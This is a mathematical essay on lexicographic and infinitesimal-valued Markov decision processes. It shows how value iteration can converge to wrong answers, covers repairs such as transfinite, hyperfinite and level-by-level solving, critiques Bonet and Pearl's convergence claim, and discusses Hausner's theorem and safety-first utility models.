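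For an MDP with one state, the Bellman operator is the map V ↦ r + γV, where r is the largest reward, and its fixed point is r/(1 − γ). With more states, the operator takes the maximum of finitely many linear maps in each state, so a finite search followed by elimination finds the fixed point. The proof depends on this structure more than on the contraction property. Replacing the maximum with another operation, such as a smooth approximation, may still give a contraction, but the existence of a fixed point then needs a new proof.

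## Why ordinary value iteration can miss the answer

A finite MDP has exactly one optimal value function over any ordered field, and policy iteration finds it in finitely many rounds. Value iteration usually only approaches its answer, so whether it succeeds depends on how we define convergence. With infinitesimals, there are two reasonable definitions. Under order convergence, value iteration fails unless it reaches the optimal value function exactly. Under coefficientwise convergence, it often succeeds but can also converge to the wrong function.

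### Two kinds of convergence

Order convergence requires the error to fall below every positive element of the field, including infinitesimals, and to stay there. With a real discount factor γ, value iteration can fail this requirement. If the first guess is wrong by 1, the error after n steps can be as large as γ^n, which is greater than the infinitesimal ε for every finite n. *On the analyticity of WLUD^∞ functions of one variable* (2021) states more generally that the order of a field like Levi-Civita's induces the discrete topology on the reals. A sequence of real numbers therefore converges in this topology only if it is eventually constant.

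Other sequences in the Levi-Civita field do order-converge. For example, the powers ε, ε², ε³, … converge to 0 because their exponents eventually exceed the leading exponent of any given positive element. Value iteration would therefore order-converge if γ were infinitesimal, such as γ = ε, but the agent would then give the next step's reward only infinitesimal weight.

The iterates of value iteration generally do not converge in a non-Archimedean field such as the Levi-Civita field, even though the field is complete. According to *On a new measure on the Levi-Civita field R* (2022), a sequence in such a field is Cauchy exactly when the differences between successive terms tend to 0. In value iteration, these differences are generally nonzero real multiples of γ^n, which shrink but stay larger in size than every infinitesimal, so the iterates are not a Cauchy sequence.

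The hyperreals are stricter still. Given any infinite list of positive hyperreals x₁, x₂, x₃, …, some positive hyperreal is smaller than all of them. To construct it, represent each x_k by a sequence of positive reals x_k(1), x_k(2), … and let

y(j) = ½ min( x₁(j), x₂(j), …, x_j(j) ).

From position k onwards, y(j) is less than x_k(j), with only finitely many exceptions before that, so y < x_k for every k. Also, y is positive because all its entries are. If a sequence differs from its supposed limit infinitely often, some positive y lies below all of those nonzero errors, so the sequence does not order-converge to that limit. A sequence of hyperreals indexed by the ordinary whole numbers therefore order-converges only if it eventually equals its limit. The same argument, applied to the gaps between terms, shows that every such Cauchy sequence is eventually constant.

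Coefficientwise convergence asks only that each level's real coefficient converge in the usual way. The sequence 1 − 2^(−n) + ε converges to 1 + ε in this sense, although its error stays above ε. The corresponding notion for the whole Levi-Civita field is weak convergence, which *Power iteration for matrices with power series entries* (2023) sets beside the strong kind. Strong convergence implies weak convergence to the same limit, but the field is not Cauchy complete for the weak kind. The partial sums of

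1 + ½ε^(1/2) + ¼ε^(2/3) + ⅛ε^(3/4) + …

illustrate the gap. Their coefficients settle down, but the limit would have infinitely many exponents below 1, which the field does not allow. This cannot happen with a fixed finite list of levels.

Coefficientwise convergence is enough for evaluating a single policy, but not always enough when the agent has a choice of actions. For a fixed policy, if γ and the transition probabilities are real, the levels stay separate, and the error at every level shrinks by a factor of γ per step.

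### A limit that does not solve the equation

Suppose γ = 1/2 and the agent has two actions in state s. Action a gives reward ε and leads to a state L that gives reward 1 per step forever. Action b gives reward 1 and ends the process. L has value 2, so a has value ε + ½ · 2 = 1 + ε. Since b has value 1, the agent should choose a.

If value iteration starts from zero, the value of L after n steps is 2 − 2 · 2^(−n), so the next step assigns the value 1 − 2^(−n) + ε to a.

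| Iteration | Current value of L | Action a | Action b | New value of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ε | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 + ε | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 3/4 + ε | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7/4 | 7/8 + ε | 1 | 1 |
| n + 1 | 2 − 2 · 2^(−n) | 1 − 2^(−n) + ε | 1 | 1 |

Action b has the higher value at every iteration, because the real shortfall 2^(−n) is always larger than ε. The iterates converge coefficientwise to 2 for L and 1 for s, or (1, 0) when we write the value of s as a pair. But this limit does not satisfy the Bellman equation, because when L is exactly 2, the right-hand side gives s the value 1 + ε.

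Stopping rules do not detect the mistake. A program normally stops when successive iterates differ by less than some threshold, and here the differences soon drop below any positive real threshold. The usual error bound also remains true, since the loss of ε is less than any positive real multiple of 2^(−n), but it does not limit the loss at level 2. Even if the reward for a were raised from ε to a million ε, b would still have the higher value at every step.

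If L starts at 3 instead, its value after n steps is 2 + 2^(−n), and the value of a is 1 + ½ · 2^(−n) + ε. Value iteration then selects a at every step, and the limit is correct. Starting from above fails, however, if the reward for a is −ε instead of ε, which makes b the better action. The value of a is then 1 + ½ · 2^(−n) − ε, so value iteration still selects a at every step, and the limit is 1 − ε instead of the correct value, 1. Starting from zero gives the correct limit in this case.

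Sometimes the iterates have no coefficientwise limit at all. Let a pay ε again, but replace L with two states that lead to each other, where the first pays 3 and the second −3. They are worth 2 and −2, so a is still worth 1 + ε. From a start at zero, the first state gets the values 3, 3/2, 9/4, 15/8, …, alternately above and below 2. Action a therefore gets

ε, 3/2 + ε, 3/4 + ε, 9/8 + ε, …

and wins every second time. The level-2 coefficient of s goes 0, 1, 0, 1, … for ever.

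### The jump at a tie

The maximum of two real numbers is a continuous function of them, but the lexicographic maximum is not. Let x be the level-1 value of a, keep its level-2 value at 1, and compare it with b:

- if x < 1, the maximum of (x, 1) and (1, 0) is (1, 0)
- if x ≥ 1, it is (x, 1).

The level-2 entry of the maximum is 0 while x is below 1 and jumps to 1 when x reaches 1. Value iteration from zero approaches the tie from below and never reaches the jump. The level-1 entry has no such jump because it is always the larger of the two first entries, so level 1 converges correctly in all of these examples.

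The jump does no harm if there are no ties at level 1, meaning that each state has a single best level-1 action under the true values. Once the level-1 errors are small compared with the gap between the best action and the next best, value iteration picks the right action at every step. From then on it evaluates a fixed policy, so every level converges. But level 2 has no influence on the best policy in such a problem. Designers add a second level to break ties, and ordinary value iteration can go wrong when ties exist.

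Value iteration avoids this problem in one common case, where level 1 contains only penalties for harm and the agent can avoid harm forever from every state. If the values start at zero, the level-1 value of every state stays at exactly 0. An action then ties for the best level-1 value exactly when it causes no harm now, so value iteration compares the right actions at level 2 from the first step. The machine from the introduction is an example, since the slow shift never injures anyone.

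Value iteration can choose the wrong action when some harm is unavoidable. Suppose action b causes one unit of harm immediately, while action a spreads the same discounted amount over all later steps. After any finite number of iterations starting from zero, the calculation still omits part of the harm from a. Value iteration therefore prefers a at level 1, even though b is equally safe and may be much better at the task.

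### Continuing past the limit

The limit of the iterates in the original example is not a solution, but we can use it as a new starting guess. Applying the Bellman operator once more gives s the value 1 + ε and leaves L at 2, and these values are exact. We can number such stages with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2, … comes a limit stage ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then a second limit stage ω · 2. Transfinite value iteration applies the operator at each successor stage and takes some kind of limit at each limit stage.

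One extra step is not always enough. Suppose that a pays ε and leads to a state M, which pays 5/4 and then moves to s or L with equal probability. With s at 1 and L at 2, M is worth 5/4 + ½ · 3/2 = 2 at level 1, so a and b still tie there. From zero, the values of M after the first few steps are 5/4, 7/4, 15/8, …, always below 2, and b wins at every finite step. At stage ω the level-1 values are exact and the level-2 values are all 0. The level-2 values then follow

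u(s) ← 1 + ½ u(M), u(M) ← ¼ u(s),

so u(s) goes 1, 1, 9/8, 9/8, 73/64, … and approaches 8/7. The iteration reaches the exact value 1 + (8/7)ε only at stage ω · 2.

The same pattern holds whenever γ and the probabilities are real and the rewards have the form a + bε. The level-1 part of the iteration is ordinary value iteration in the reals, so it converges to the exact level-1 values by stage ω. At that stage we can take the coefficientwise limit at level 2, or any bounded values if the coefficients keep alternating. Level 1 no longer changes, so the ties are exact. The level-2 part is then ordinary value iteration over the tied actions only, and it is exact at stage ω · 2. With k levels, stage ω · k is enough.

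Transfinite value iteration has already been used with real-valued costs. Yu (2014), in *On Convergence of Value Iteration*, studies undiscounted problems in which costs can have either sign, and credits Maitra and Sudderth with introducing it for non-negative costs. A standard example shows why they needed it. In the starting state, the agent picks any whole number m, waits m steps for free and then pays 1, so every choice costs 1 in total. But after k rounds of value iteration from zero, the starting state's estimated cost is still 0, because the agent can pick an m larger than k. The estimate for each waiting state does reach 1 in the limit, so applying the operator once more to these limits gives the starting state its correct cost of 1.

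Yu's version keeps the larger of the old and new values at each step, and at a limit stage it uses the supremum of all earlier values. Starting from zero, it reaches the optimal cost function whenever that function is non-negative, though it may have to run through all the countable ordinals. Yu also proves that transfinite stages are unnecessary if there are finitely many states and the optimal costs are finite and non-negative. With infinitesimals, however, even a problem with just s, L and a terminal state needs them.

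The values of L in our example, 1, 3/2, 7/4, …, have no least upper bound once there are infinitesimals, so the limit stages have to use coefficients instead of the supremum.

Continuing past the limit cannot help if the limit is already a wrong fixed point. Yu gives an undiscounted example with three states. State 0 costs nothing and leads back to itself. State 1 costs 1 and leads to state 0. In state 2 the agent can stay for free or move to state 1 at a cost of −1, so either way its total cost is 0. Starting from zero, one round of value iteration gives the three states costs of 0, 1 and −1. These satisfy the Bellman equation because staying in state 2 for free preserves its wrong value of −1, so plain value iteration never changes them. This cannot happen in a discounted MDP with finitely many states, even with infinitesimals, because the Bellman equation then has only one solution.

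### Running for a hyperfinite number of steps

Instead of adding stages after all the whole numbers, we can let the number of steps be an infinite whole number in the hyperreals. In the original example, a beats b once 2^(−n) < ε. More generally, if the first guess gives a value for a that is wrong by D, then a wins once Dγ^n < ε, or

n > log(D/ε) / log(1/γ).

Here D = 1, so the condition is n > log(1/ε)/log(1/γ), where n is the number of steps completed before the comparison. If ε is infinitesimal, n must be infinite.

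For a small real ε, the same formula gives an ordinary number. With ε = 10^(−6), the right-hand side is about 19.93, so a first has the higher value at iteration 21, after 20 earlier iterations. With ε = 10^(−3) this happens at iteration 11, and with ε = 10^(−9) at iteration 31. Making ε a thousand times smaller therefore adds only ten iterations at γ = 1/2. The number of iterations depends much more on γ. If γ = 0.99 and b gives a reward of 99, so that the two actions still tie at level 1, then D = 99, and with ε = 10^(−6) action a first has the higher value at iteration 1833.

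These finite runs also give the hyperreal version a concrete meaning. Let ε be the hyperreal ⟨1/j⟩, represented by the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. For each j, we run ordinary value iteration with the real number 1/j in place of ε for N(j) steps, where N(j) is a whole number greater than log₂ j. Action a has the higher value at the next comparison in every run, so it also has the higher value in the hyperreals after N = ⟨N(j)⟩ steps, a hyperfinite horizon represented by finite horizons that lengthen as 1/j shrinks.

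Choosing the right action takes fewer steps than finding the right value. If 2^(−N) equals ε/2, the next iterate for s is 1 + ε/2, which is too low by ε/2. Doubling the number of steps brings the error below ε², so both levels are correct.

This holds beyond the example. For real rewards, the error after n steps is at most γ^n times the initial error. This bound transfers to infinite n, so we can always choose N to make the error less than ε². A policy is greedy for an approximate value function if it picks the action with the largest bracket. By another standard bound, such a policy loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the error of the approximation, which here is at most a real multiple of ε². But if the rewards have the form a + bε and γ and the probabilities are real, any two stationary policies differ in value by a number of the same form. No positive number of that form is as small as a real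 multiple of ε², so the loss is zero and the policy is exactly optimal.

This argument cannot be stated in the Levi-Civita field, because the field does not contain log(1/ε). That number is infinite but smaller than ε^(−q) for every positive q. Every positive infinite element of the field has a leading term cε^(−q) with q > 0, so it exceeds ε^(−q/2).

### Solving one level before the next

The third repair avoids the limit at level 1 by solving the level-1 problem exactly, using elimination or policy iteration. In the example, this gives L the value 2 and s the value 1, with a and b exactly tied. The repair then keeps only the tied actions and solves the level-2 problem, in which a has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0. The level-2 values are 1 for s and 0 for L, so the full value of s is 1 + ε.

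The last level can safely use ordinary value iteration, because no lower level depends on its ties. Every level above it must be solved exactly. If a program solves level 1 only to nine decimal places, it may compute the value of a as 0.999999999 and discard a, repeating the original mistake. Transfinite iteration also makes the levels exact, one at each limit stage.

### Bonet and Pearl's order-of-magnitude MDPs

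Bonet and Pearl (2013), in *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs*, a paper that dates from 2002, took a different view of the matter and claimed that ordinary value iteration works. Their aim was to plan with rough knowledge, where a designer can tell likely events from unlikely ones but has no figures. The designer gives each outcome a rank: 0 if it is probable, 1 if it is improbable, 2 if it is very improbable, and so on. Bonet and Pearl then turn rank k into a probability of order ε^k. For five outcomes with ranks 0, 0, 1, 1 and 5, their formula gives

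½(1 − ε − ε⁵), ½(1 − ε − ε⁵), ½(ε − ε⁵), ½(ε − ε⁵) and 2ε⁵,

which add up to 1.

Bonet and Pearl don't compute with ranks alone because ranks lose too much information. Two risks of order ε add up to another risk of order ε, so sums never move to a higher order. They observe that values computed from ranks alone are usually the same in every state except the goal, which makes them useless for choosing actions.

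Their values are Laurent series in ε with the usual order. To define convergence, they fix a real number ρ > 0 and measure the size of a series by

‖Σ a_k ε^k‖ = Σ |a_k| ρ^(−k).

For example, 3 − 2ε has size 3 + 2/ρ. The distance from 1 − 2^(−n) + ε to 1 + ε is 2^(−n), which tends to 0, so convergence in this distance is a form of coefficientwise convergence. The space of all series of finite size is complete, and Banach's theorem seems to apply again.

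Bonet and Pearl's only condition for convergence is that the real discount factor be less than 1. The sizes of probabilities such as 1 − ε and ε add up to 1 + 2/ρ, which exceeds 1, so they choose ρ large enough to keep the discount factor times this sum below 1. They state that the Bellman operator is then a contraction, that the Bellman equation has a unique solution, that value iteration finds it, and that the greedy policy for that solution is the best stationary policy.

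The example with a and b satisfies their assumptions once we turn its rewards into negative costs, but value iteration does not find the solution. The operator is not a contraction either. With the original reward signs, suppose two guesses agree everywhere except at L, where one has 2 and the other 2 − η for some small real η > 0, so the distance between them is η. After one application of the operator, s has the values 1 + ε and 1, which are 1/ρ apart, so the distance grows if η is less than 1/ρ. A larger ρ does not help, because we can always choose η smaller than 1/ρ.

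The mistake lies in a step that is valid for real numbers: if the gap between two maxima lies between 0 and some bound, its absolute value is at most that bound. Here the gap at s is ε, which lies between 0 and η/2 in the order of the series, but its norm is 1/ρ, which may be far larger than η/2. Bounding a number in the order therefore does not bound its norm.

Most of what Bonet and Pearl wanted survives for a finite MDP. The Bellman equation has a unique solution, and the greedy policy for it is the best stationary one, because the proofs by elimination and policy iteration need no norm. Value iteration is the part that fails, and it can fail in the kind of problem that they had in mind, with positive real costs and ε only in the probabilities. Suppose that b costs 1 and ends the process. Action a costs nothing at first and then leads, with probability 1 − ε, to a state that costs 1 per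 step, but with probability ε to one that costs 2 per step. With γ = 1/2, a costs

½ [ (1 − ε) · 2 + ε · 4 ] = 1 + ε,

so b is cheaper. After n steps from zero, value iteration puts the cost of a at (1 − 2^(−n))(1 + ε), which is less than 1 for every ordinary n. It picks a for ever and ignores the unlikely bad outcome.

Bonet and Pearl extend their theorem to partially observable MDPs, in which the agent has to infer its state from observations, and their proof reuses the same step. The counterexample applies there too, since an agent that always observes its state is a special case. It is less certain that a solution exists in this setting, because the agent may have infinitely many possible belief states, and the arguments for the finite case do not cover that.

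### Algebraic MDPs

*Algebraic Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Spanjaard and Weng, 2005) requires much less of its numbers. It takes rewards from one semiring and measures uncertainty in another. *Axiomatic Foundations for a Class of Generalized Expected Utility* (Weng, 2012) defines a semiring as a set with an operation ⊕ that resembles addition and an operation ⊗ that resembles multiplication and distributes over ⊕. A semiring need not allow subtraction or division. The non-negative reals with ordinary addition and multiplication are one example. The ranks that Bonet and Pearl start from are another, with the minimum as ⊕ and addition as ⊗.

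Lexicographic pairs also fit the definition, without needing a real-valued score. Let ⊕ be the lexicographic maximum and ⊗ the entry-by-entry sum, and add an element −∞ below all pairs as the zero. The distributive law holds because adding the same pair to two others does not change which is larger. *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (2023) also aims at this kind of generality, and notes that an earlier abstract framework leaves out programs whose values are not real numbers, among others.

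Measuring uncertainty in a richer number system can remove one objection to lexicographic preferences. Under one of Weng's axioms, if an option lies strictly between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. With rewards of 1, ε and 0, lexicographic preferences violate this axiom because no real probability of winning 1 is worth exactly ε. If probabilities can be infinitesimal, winning 1 with probability ε is worth exactly ε. Weng also derives a form of dynamic consistency, in which replacing part of a gamble with something better never makes the whole worse. This property lets a planner work backwards from the last step.

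Perny and colleagues treat finding an optimal policy over a finite horizon as a path problem in a graph, and use this to justify solving their algebraic Bellman equations with the Jacobi algorithm. Like value iteration, the algorithm recomputes all values at once from those of the previous round. It needs only as many rounds as the horizon has steps, so the result does not depend on a limit. The semiring axioms could not guarantee a limit, because they contain no notion of convergence.

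The finite horizon also keeps the counterexample from applying to algebraic MDPs. If the process lasts h steps, choosing a yields ε and then h − 1 discounted rewards from L, for a total of 1 − 2^(−(h−1)) + ε, which is less than the 1 from b. So b is the best first action for every finite horizon, and value iteration correctly chooses it, while a is better only if the rewards from L continue forever.

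## The lexicographic Bellman equation, solved level by level

Solving each level exactly before starting the next avoids the limits that mislead value iteration, and it works for any finite number of levels. Take an MDP with finitely many states and actions, real probabilities, a real γ below 1, and rewards with k levels, r₁ to r_k. The procedure has three steps:

1. Solve the ordinary Bellman equation for r₁ exactly, for example by policy iteration. Call the solution V₁.
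2. In each state s, keep only the actions whose bracket r₁(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) equals V₁(s).
3. Solve the Bellman equation for r₂ with the kept actions only, discard those that fall short of its solution V₂, and carry on in the same way to level k.

Some action always attains the maximum, so no state runs out of actions. The vector V = (V₁, …, V_k) solves the lexicographic Bellman equation

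V(s) = lexmax over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where lexmax picks the largest vector in the lexicographic order. Step 2 keeps exactly the actions with the largest first entry, and step 3 looks for the largest second entry among them.

### What a discarded action costs

The procedure relies on the claim that every policy built from kept actions is optimal at level 1. If such a policy π is stationary, then V₁ = r₁^π + γP^π V₁, because π uses only actions that attain the maximum. The value of π is the only solution to this linear equation, so it equals V₁.

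A second argument also covers policies that remember the past or randomise. Let g(s, a) be the amount by which the bracket for action a falls short of V₁(s). It is zero for kept actions and positive for discarded ones. By this definition, the expected level-1 reward at step t is

E[r₁(s_t, a_t)] = E[V₁(s_t)] − γE[V₁(s_(t+1))] − E[g(s_t, a_t)].

Multiply by γ^t and add up the steps from 0 to n − 1. The V₁ terms cancel in pairs, except for the first and the last, which leaves V₁(s₀) − γ^n E[V₁(s_n)]. Level 1 is real, so the last term vanishes as n grows, and

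level-1 value of the policy = V₁(s₀) − Σ γ^t E[g(s_t, a_t)].

A policy is therefore optimal at level 1 from s₀ exactly when it takes discarded actions with probability zero. So kept actions lose no value at level 1, and step 2 discards no action that would be usable at level 2. Repeating the argument at each level shows that the final policy is lexicographically best among all policies from every starting state.

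### A tie and a near-tie

Suppose a plant can be old, clean or leaking, and γ = 1/2. The level 1 reward is minus the pollution released, and the level 2 reward is output. An old plant can flush its tanks, which releases one unit of pollution now and leaves the plant clean, or patch them, which releases nothing now but leaves the plant leaking forever.

| State | Action | Reward (level 1, level 2) | Next state |
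|---|---|---|---|
| old | flush | (−1, 0) | clean |
| old | patch | (0, 0) | leaking |
| leaking | normal speed | (−1, 1) | leaking |
| leaking | full speed | (−1.001, 100) | leaking |
| clean | run | (0, 2) | clean |

At level 1, the clean plant has value 0 and the leaking plant has value −2. In the leaking state, full speed gives −1.001 + ½ · (−2) = −2.001, which is less than −2, so the procedure discards that action. In the old state, flushing gives −1 + 0 = −1 and patching gives 0 + ½ · (−2) = −1, so the procedure keeps both.

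At level 2, the clean plant is worth 4. The leaking plant can now run only at normal speed, so it is worth 2. Flushing is worth ½ · 4 = 2 and patching ½ · 2 = 1, so the operator should flush. The full values are (−1, 2) for the old plant, (−2, 2) for the leaking one and (0, 4) for the clean one.

The levels cannot be solved separately and combined afterwards. Solving level 2 alone gives the leaking plant a value of 200, which assumes it will run at full speed, and patching then appears to be worth 100. An operator who used that figure to break the tie would patch, find full speed forbidden, and end up with (−1, 1). Value iteration from zero would also choose to patch.

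In the near-tie, strict priority rules out running a leaking plant at full speed for ever, even though this would yield 198 more units of discounted output and only 0.002 more units of discounted pollution. A designer who would accept that trade can permit some slack. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) does so in its version of the level-by-level method. *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues) keeps the strict order. Its method first minimises the probability of an unsafe outcome, records the permitted actions as a mask, and then maximises the return among the safest policies.

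### Hausner's theorem

So far the designer has chosen to use vectors. Shakerinava and colleagues ask which preferences require them, starting from a theorem that Hausner proved in 1954 about preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Von Neumann and Morgenstern had imposed four axioms on such preferences. Completeness requires that any two lotteries be comparable, and transitivity requires that the comparisons form no cycles. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leave the preference between them unchanged. Continuity, which Weng also assumes, requires that if a lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two be equally good. Preferences that satisfy all four axioms maximise the expected value of a real utility. Hausner dropped continuity and showed that the other three axioms still give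 expected utilities, but as vectors compared lexicographically. These vectors are unique up to a change u ↦ Au + b, where A is a lower-triangular matrix (zeros above the diagonal) with positive diagonal entries.

Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem with a finite number of levels, which needs an extra assumption when there are infinitely many outcomes. For example, a preference over lotteries on outcomes o₁, o₂, o₃, … could favor the lottery with the higher probability of o₁, break ties by the probability of o₂, and so on. This preference satisfies the three axioms and never ranks two different lotteries as equally good. But any linear map from this infinite-dimensional set of lotteries to vectors with d entries gives some pair of different lotteries the same vector, so it cannot represent the preference. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) treats the finite-dimensional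 representation as a separate case. A designer who starts from a short list of objectives has already assumed that finitely many levels are enough.

### Discount factors that are matrices

In the sequential setting the outcomes are finite sequences of events. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness, under which putting the same event e in front of two futures never changes the preference between them. The only exceptions are terminal events, after which the future makes no difference at all. They then derive the recursion

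u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ),

where e·τ is the event e followed by the sequence τ, r(e) is a reward vector and Γ(e) is a matrix that plays the part of the discount factor. The derivation is short. If e is not terminal, u(τ) and u(e·τ) are two utility functions for the same preferences over futures. Hausner's uniqueness result says that one must be a lower-triangular change of the other, and Γ(e) and r(e) are names for the matrix and the shift. For terminal events, Γ(e) is zero.

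With two levels the recursion becomes

u₁(e·τ) = r₁(e) + Γ₁₁ u₁(τ)
u₂(e·τ) = r₂(e) + Γ₂₁ u₁(τ) + Γ₂₂ u₂(τ).

The present value at level 1 can't depend on the future value at level 2. Suppose that the first line also contained 0.01 · u₂(τ), and let Γ₁₁ = 1. The future (1, 0) is better than (0, 1000), but when they follow the event, the first entries would be 1 and 10 plus the same constant, so the preference would reverse. A negative coefficient would reverse the order of two futures that tie at level 1. The present value at level 2 can depend on the future value at level 1, through Γ₂₁, without changing the order of any two futures. If they differ at level 1, that difference decides between them, and if they tie there, Γ₂₁ adds the same amount to both.

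Numbers with infinitesimals behave similarly. On the first two levels, multiplying by a discount factor a + bε acts as a 2×2 matrix with a on the diagonal and b below it.

Shakerinava and colleagues note that earlier work usually assumes diagonal matrices. To recover one fixed discount factor γ for all levels, they replace memorylessness with an axiom that amounts to

u(e·τ₁) + γu(τ₂) = u(e·τ₂) + γu(τ₁)

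for all futures τ₁ and τ₂. Taking τ₂ to be the empty sequence, with utility zero, gives u(e·τ) = u(e) + γu(τ). This is the model that the three-step procedure solves.

### One outcome that nothing can offset

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many levels a designer needs. Shakerinava and colleagues get exactly two from a condition called Safety First, together with continuity among the safe lotteries. Under Safety First, any lottery with a positive chance of a particular unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery with no chance of it. An earlier paper, *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, proves a similar theorem from an axiom of "incommensurable preference" for outcomes outside a well-behaved set.

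Safety First and independence together imply that a lottery with a higher probability of safety is better. Let lottery p be safe with probability α and lottery q with a smaller probability β. Both contain the unsafe outcome with probability at least 1 − α, so independence lets us remove that common part and rescale. The rest of p is entirely safe, but the rest of q still has probability (α − β)/α of the unsafe outcome, so p is better. When α = β, the comparison depends only on the safe parts.

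The utility vector is (0, u′) for a safe outcome with ordinary utility u′, and (−1, 0) for the unsafe outcome. A lottery with a 1/3 chance of the unsafe outcome, a 1/2 chance of x and a 1/6 chance of y therefore has utility (−1/3, u′(x)/2 + u′(y)/6). The first entry is the probability of a safe outcome minus 1.

For sequences, the recursion after a non-terminal event e becomes

u(e·τ) = ( u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ) ),

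where r(e) is now a real number. In matrix form, Γ(e) has 1 and 0 in its top row and r(e) and γ(e) in its bottom row. The top-left entry has to be 1 because a disaster must count as the same disaster however many events come before it.

The entry below it makes a reward count only in runs that end safely, because 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. Suppose one plan collects a reward of 10 and then takes a 0.1 risk of disaster, while another takes the risk first and collects the reward only if no disaster occurs. Without discounting, both have the utility (−0.1, 9). If the designer instead added up rewards at level 2, the first plan would get 10 at that level and the second 9. The two models rank plans the same way on safety but can break ties differently.

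### The fundamental theorem and its proof

The fundamental theorem for ordinary finite MDPs is that a policy is optimal from every starting state if and only if it always takes actions with the highest optimal value. In Theorem 7, Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to lexicographic rewards with matrices Γ(e). It follows that some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

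The proof in their Appendix C.6 maximises only real numbers. This avoids the need for a least upper bound of all attainable value vectors, which a bounded set such as (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), … may not have. The proof takes the maximum of the first entry over all policies, restricts each state to the actions that attain it, and then maximises the second entry in the smaller MDP. The appendix says each maximum exists because the values are bounded and the set of policies is compact. This argument also requires the values to depend continuously on the policy, which they do in a finite discounted model. Policy iteration gives the same maxima without using compactness.

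The future level-1 value contributes to level 2 through Γ₂₁, so the proof has to move this contribution into the reward before treating level 2 as an ordinary problem. This is possible because all remaining policies have the same level-1 value V₁(s′) from each next state s′. The proof adds Γ₂₁(e) E[V₁(s′)] to the level-2 reward, where the expectation is over next states. This is correct only if the event and the next state are uncorrelated. Suppose two events are equally likely. The first has Γ₂₁ = 1 and leads to a state worth −1 at level 1, and the second has Γ₂₁ = 0 and leads to a state worth 0. The true contribution is −1/2, but the proof's formula gives ½ · (−½) = −1/4. Using V₁(s′) for the state that actually follows corrects the error. The new reward then depends on the event and the next state together, which an MDP allows, and the rest of the proof still holds.

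### When level 1 has no discount

Theorem 7 in the preprint requires every diagonal entry of Γ(e) to be below 1 (Assumption 2). In the safety-first model, the top-left entry of Γ(e) is 1 for every non-terminal event, so the theorem doesn't cover the example that motivates the paper. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Shakerinava and colleagues claim in general terms that optimal policies keep many desirable properties of the scalar case.

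The corollary can fail without this assumption. Suppose level 1 is the undiscounted probability of reaching a goal. In the starting state the agent can go to the goal at once or wait, and each wait gives a reward of 1 at level 2, where the discount factor is 1/2. Waiting n times and then going has value (1, 2 − 2 · 2^(−n)), so one more wait is always better. But waiting for ever has value (0, 2), because the agent never reaches the goal, so no policy is optimal. The level-by-level procedure would keep both actions at level 1, since waiting doesn't reduce the best achievable probability, and would then select waiting for ever at level 2.

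Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, exclude such cases in stochastic shortest path problems, where an agent incurs costs until it reaches a goal. They assume that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, and that every policy that might fail to do so has an infinite level-1 cost. An optimal policy that reaches the goal then exists. Travel time can meet the second condition as the level-1 cost, but the probability of a disaster can't, because it never exceeds 1, if the agent is able to avoid the goal forever.

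For the safety-first model, the sign of the rewards does what the discount did. Level 1 contains only penalties, which places it among the problems that Strauch (1966), in *Negative dynamic programming*, studied. Hordijk, in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, contrasts them with Blackwell's positive problems, to which the goal example belongs. Let q(s) be the lowest achievable probability of disaster from s. It is 1 at a disaster, 0 at a safe end, and elsewhere satisfies

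q(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′).

This equation can have many solutions. Suppose the agent can wait safely for ever or cross a road with a 0.1 chance of disaster. Then q = min(q, 0.1), and every number from 0 to 0.1 is a solution, but the correct one is 0. Policy iteration can stop at a wrong solution. If it starts from the policy of crossing, waiting also appears to carry a risk of 0.1, so switching to waiting doesn't look like an improvement.

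The smallest non-negative solution is always the lowest achievable probability of disaster. Let x be any non-negative solution with the correct values at the terminal states. Under a policy whose actions attain the minimum in its equation, the expected value of x stays at x(s₀) at every step. Since x is 1 at a disaster and at least 0 elsewhere, the probability of disaster within n steps is at most x(s₀). This holds for every n, so the probability of disaster at any time is also at most x(s₀). Every such solution is therefore at least as large as the lowest achievable probability, which is itself a solution. The same argument applied to q shows that every policy built from kept actions is optimal at level 1, as it was with discounting.

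Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Total Expected Rewards in Markov Decision Processes as Least Fixed Points*, prove a more general version that allows infinitely many states and infinite costs. The minimal expected cost is the least solution of the Bellman equation, iterating from zero produces values that increase to it, and a cost-minimising policy always exists.

A limit from below isn't enough when lower levels need exact ties, but if there are finitely many states, a search gives an exact answer. The search starts with all states except disasters and repeatedly removes any state in which every action might lead to a disaster or a removed state. In the states that remain, the agent can avoid disaster forever, so q = 0. From a removed state, every policy has at least a fixed positive probability η of disaster within as many steps as there are states. Two solutions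 that agree on the remaining states can therefore differ by at most 1 − η times their largest difference, so they are equal. Policy iteration on the removed states then finds the unique correct solution.

Once level 1 is solved exactly, level 2 has the rewards (1 − q(s′)) r(e) and the discount factors γ(e). If the discount factors are all below 1, level 2 is an ordinary discounted problem. A finite safety-first model then has a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, even though Theorem 7 as stated doesn't apply to it.

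### The contrast with constrained MDPs

Constrained MDPs also separate safety from reward. The goal is to maximise one expected total while keeping others within limits, for example to maximise expected output with at most a 0.1 probability of disaster. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy may have to randomise, and that there may be no single stationary policy that is best from every starting state.

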